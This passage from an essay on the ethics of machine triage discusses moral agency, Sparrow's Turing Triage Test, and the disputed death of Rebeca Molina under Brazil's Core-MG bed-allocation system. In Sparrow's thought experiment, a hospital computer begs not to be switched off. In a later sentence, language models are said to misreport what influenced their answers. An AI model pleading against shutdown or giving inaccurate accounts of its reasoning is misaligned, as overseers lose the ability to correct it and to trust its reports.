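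Purves and colleagues support the claim that reasons matter by imagining a racist who joins the army so that he can legally kill people he hates. He follows every order and obeys the laws of war. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him if a soldier with better motives could do the same job. Purves and colleagues treat this concern as one consideration among others, so an army might be justified in using a machine that did much less harm than its soldiers.

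The example is less convincing when applied to rescue. The racist's motive is hatred, which a machine doesn't have. A closer comparison is a lifeguard who cares nothing for the swimmers and works only for his wages. If he saves as many people as his colleagues do, few families will complain.

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Carissa Véliz argues in "Moral Zombies" (2021) that algorithms are moral zombies. In her view, they can harm people, but because they can't feel pain or pleasure, they don't understand what harming someone means, and so can't be autonomous or accountable in the way moral agents are.

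Robert Sparrow gives a different argument in "Why machines cannot be moral" (2021), drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. He thinks a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, not just for anyone who might be in the same situation. He also thinks the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. If a doctor who has lost patients tells a father that nobody could have saved his daughter, her history gives her words some authority. A machine could produce the same sentence, but it has no such history.

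One reply is that an agent can respond to reasons without feeling anything. Christian List's "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021) compares AI systems with companies and other organised groups. A company has no experiences of its own, but it can weigh considerations and change its plans, and we hold it responsible for what it does. Similarly, a triage system might count as responsive to reasons if its choice changes with a patient's prospects but not with the order in which a doctor lists the patients. Véliz could answer that companies are made up of people who do feel and can be ashamed of what the company did. This important difference suggests that a hospital should keep people who can feel shame in charge of its triage system.

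Another reply is that patients may care more about being saved than about the motives of whoever saves them. Suppose a caring triage officer saves 55 of every 100 patients and an unfeeling system saves 60. People who don't yet know whether they will need a bed have a strong reason to prefer the system, and it would be hard to justify the five additional deaths to the patients' families by citing the officer's motives. If compassion helps the officer notice things that the system misses, the number of patients she saves should already reflect this.

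Sparrow's argument is stronger when applied to what happens after the choice. A patient may be happy to let a machine rank the queue but want a human being to tell her husband why she lost her place in it, and these two wishes are consistent.

### The Turing Triage Test

In an earlier paper, "The Turing Triage Test" (2004), Sparrow asked when a machine could take the place of a patient in a triage decision. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal that a machine can think if it can pass for a person in conversation. Sparrow imagines a hospital that loses its power supply. A senior doctor first has to choose which of two patients to keep on life support. Later, when the power runs lower, she has to choose between the remaining patient and the hospital's intelligent computer, which begs her not to switch it off and will be destroyed if she does.

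The machine passes the test if choosing between it and a patient is the same sort of dilemma as choosing between two patients, so that it might sometimes be reasonable to save the machine and let the patient die. Sparrow thinks future machines could well pass if being a person means having certain mental abilities, such as reasoning and planning. He takes this as a reason to doubt that account of persons. He prefers an account on which our idea of a person depends on responses such as remorse, grief and sympathy. We can understand a doctor being haunted by a patient's death for the rest of her life. Sparrow thinks we can't seriously imagine her feeling the same way about a computer, so the machine fails the test.

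A utilitarian would ask whether the computer has any welfare. If it can enjoy its existence or suffer, its survival has some value in the formula, whatever the doctor feels afterwards. This seems a safer test than remorse, because people have often killed others without remorse, and their victims were still persons. Sparrow could say that remorse would have been appropriate in those cases even though nobody felt it. But he would then need some way to tell when remorse is appropriate, and the mental abilities he sets aside seem an obvious first thing to consider.

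### The death of Rebeca Molina

In June 2026 a Brazilian family blamed a bed-allocation system for the death of Rebeca Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist. According to Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed*, Molina entered hospital on 2 June with what doctors believed were gallstones. She ended up in a hospital in São João Nepomuceno, in the state of Minas Gerais, and her condition quickly got worse. She waited five days for an intensive care bed, although her family went to court to speed up the transfer. The bed was about 300 kilometres away, and she died within hours of reaching it. The recorded cause of death is septic shock, but the family says doctors are still investigating whether something else, such as botulism, contributed.

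Her twin sister, Sâmela Furtado, also a lawyer, told the Brazilian outlet MG1 that Molina should have scored 10 for severity but that the system, Core-MG, would accept only 6.8. IBTimes UK quotes her as saying that patients with scores of 6.9 or 8 could therefore go ahead of Molina, and that the score did not rise as new test results came in. She also said bedside doctors had lost the power to decide who was seriously ill. IBTimes UK reports that the family is suing over the death, while Gizmodo mentions only the earlier attempt to force a transfer.

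The state health department disputes this account. It told MG1 that Core-MG had not fundamentally changed the criteria for managing patients or finding beds, that Molina was registered immediately, and that the choice of bed depends on a patient's clinical needs as well as distance. In *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*, an article from the state government's news agency, Agência Minas, officials say the system only makes a first classification and that regulating doctors, who allocate beds for the state, then reassess every request.

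Both accounts could be true, since the doctors treating Molina may have been unable to change her score while a regulating doctor elsewhere could have. An investigator would need to know whether a regulating doctor looked at her case, how often, and with which test results. No published investigation appears to have settled this or established whether her score of 6.8 was wrong.

The wider evidence about Core-MG is mixed. In May, the newspaper Estado de Minas (2026) reported that a judge had suspended the rollout at the request of state prosecutors, who wanted a gradual change from the old platform, SUSFácil, but Core-MG was in use when Molina fell ill. The city of Juiz de Fora sued the state on 9 June. *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026) reports the city's complaint that the state had not transferred the old platform's data properly and that this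 made the queues harder to manage.

Agência Minas says deaths fell by 36% in the system's first month compared with the same period a year earlier. If Core-MG caused this, it has saved many more people than it is accused of failing. But the comparison covers one month in each year, and the state also says it has added 30% more intensive care beds in recent years, which could explain part of the fall. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026) describes a hearing on 1 July at which prosecutors said they could not see how many patients had died while waiting for a place. A regulating doctor, Airton Carlos da Silva, said that he and his colleagues had no part in designing the system and got too little training, and that it had sent patients to hospitals not equipped to treat them. By late August, four town governments told the regional newspaper Folha da Manhã that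 communication with the central office had improved but that some serious cases still waited a long time.

If the system did fail Molina, it could have done so in several ways, which call for different remedies.

| Possible fault | What would show it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The score was wrong | Her test results should have produced a higher score | Better data or a better scoring method |
| Nobody could override the score | A doctor tried to raise her priority and failed, or no regulating doctor reviewed her case in time | A fast review by a doctor who can change the order |
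| The ranking itself was unjustified | The score followed the rules, but the rules put her behind people with weaker claims | A public decision about what the score should measure |

It is also possible that the score made little difference because no suitable bed was free.

Furtado said that her sister was not just a number, which sounds like an objection to ranking patients at all. But if Molina had scored 10, the patient with an 8, who may also have a sister, would have waited longer. Ranking can also protect people. A speaker in an older Agência Minas article about SUSFácil recalled that doctors or politicians used to refer patients, who did not always meet the clinical criteria. A patient with no influential friends would have had little chance then.

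The case also does not show what happens when a machine maximises expected welfare, because Core-MG ranks patients by severity, while the formula ranks them by how much they would gain. Suppose intensive care would raise the chance of survival from 5% to 15% for a patient with a severity score of 10, and from 50% to 90% for a patient with a score of 7. Core-MG would rank the first patient higher, but a machine maximising expected welfare would choose the second. Molina's family could have a complaint under either rule, depending on how much an earlier transfer would have helped her.

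Patients in Minas Gerais also died waiting for beds before Core-MG existed. *Mulher com leucemia morre esperando vaga em hospital* (Novais, 2026) describes a woman with leukaemia who died in an urgent care unit in Juiz de Fora in November 2022. A court had ordered her transfer within 24 hours, but it never happened. The state argued that it had no beds or qualified staff available. In 2026 an appeal judge held that this did not excuse the state or the city, but he reduced the compensation they must pay each of her four children from R$50,000 to R$35,000 because public budgets are limited. Under the ruling, the authorities must answer for a shortage, which is close to what Williams and Marcus meant by a claim that still holds after it is overridden.

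### Dividing the work

Minas Gerais already separates the doctors who treat patients from those who allocate beds. White and Lo's 2020 plan for rationing ventilators gave a triage officer a similar role. The arrangement lets the doctor at the bedside argue for her own patient, while the officer compares everyone in the queue. It also makes a patient less likely to get a bed because his doctor likes him. But the officer sees only what the hospitals have entered. In Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos*, Poliana Lopes, the deputy health secretary, says that the system depends on hospital staff filling in the required fields well. If they miss something or the patient deteriorates overnight, the officer's comparison will be impartial but based on inaccurate descriptions.

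Giving the bedside doctor an override would help with this, but if every doctor adds three points to her patient's score, the order stays the same and the scores become meaningless. If only the most forceful doctors do it, their patients get the beds. A better arrangement would let the bedside doctor demand an immediate review, with a written reason, and leave the decision to an officer who has no patient in the queue. The hospital could later check whether the patients who moved up were in greater need.

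Courts can also override the queue, as Molina's family hoped. The judge hears from one family and usually knows nothing about the patient who will lose the bed. TJMG (2023), the state court of Minas Gerais, advised its judges to look first at a reasoned medical report or the patient's registration in the system, and to consult the regulation centre where possible. Consulting the centre is sensible because only it can speak for the other patients.

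Lazarus (2026) argues in *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide* that organ allocation must stay accountable to people, even though algorithms can rank candidates quickly. But an algorithm that only assists can still have a lot of power. If doctors read requests in the order a machine has ranked them, a patient with a mistakenly low score may wait hours before anyone can disagree. Letting doctors override the ranking does little good unless someone also checks a sample of cases from the bottom of the list.

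Another way to divide the work combines public rules with personal explanations. A legislature or health authority decides in advance what the score should measure, a machine applies the rule, and a person explains the result. That person should tell the family what score the patient got, which facts determined it, who reviewed it and how to challenge it. An explicit formula makes this fairly easy. A language model's account of its own choice is less useful, since such accounts often include denials that a remark influenced the answer when it demonstrably did. The person who explains should also have some power to act on what the family says, so that if the family points out a missing test result, the person can get the score corrected.

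Orr and Wolff's division of work between health authorities and doctors can include a machine. The authority decides how many beds to fund, the machine and the triage officers allocate them, and the bedside doctor looks after her patient whether or not he gets one. This answers part of the charge of coldness, because a doctor who did not have to rank her patient can sit with him without divided loyalties. The risk is that the doctor can blame the score, the officer can blame the data, and the authority can say that it never chose between any two patients.

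Marcus's account suggests that some of that responsibility should go to the people who set the budget for intensive care beds. She thought that if we can't meet all of our duties, we have a further duty to arrange our lives and institutions so that our duties conflict less often. A triage officer can't do much about this during a shift, but the people who set the budget can, and they should see the records of patients who died waiting.
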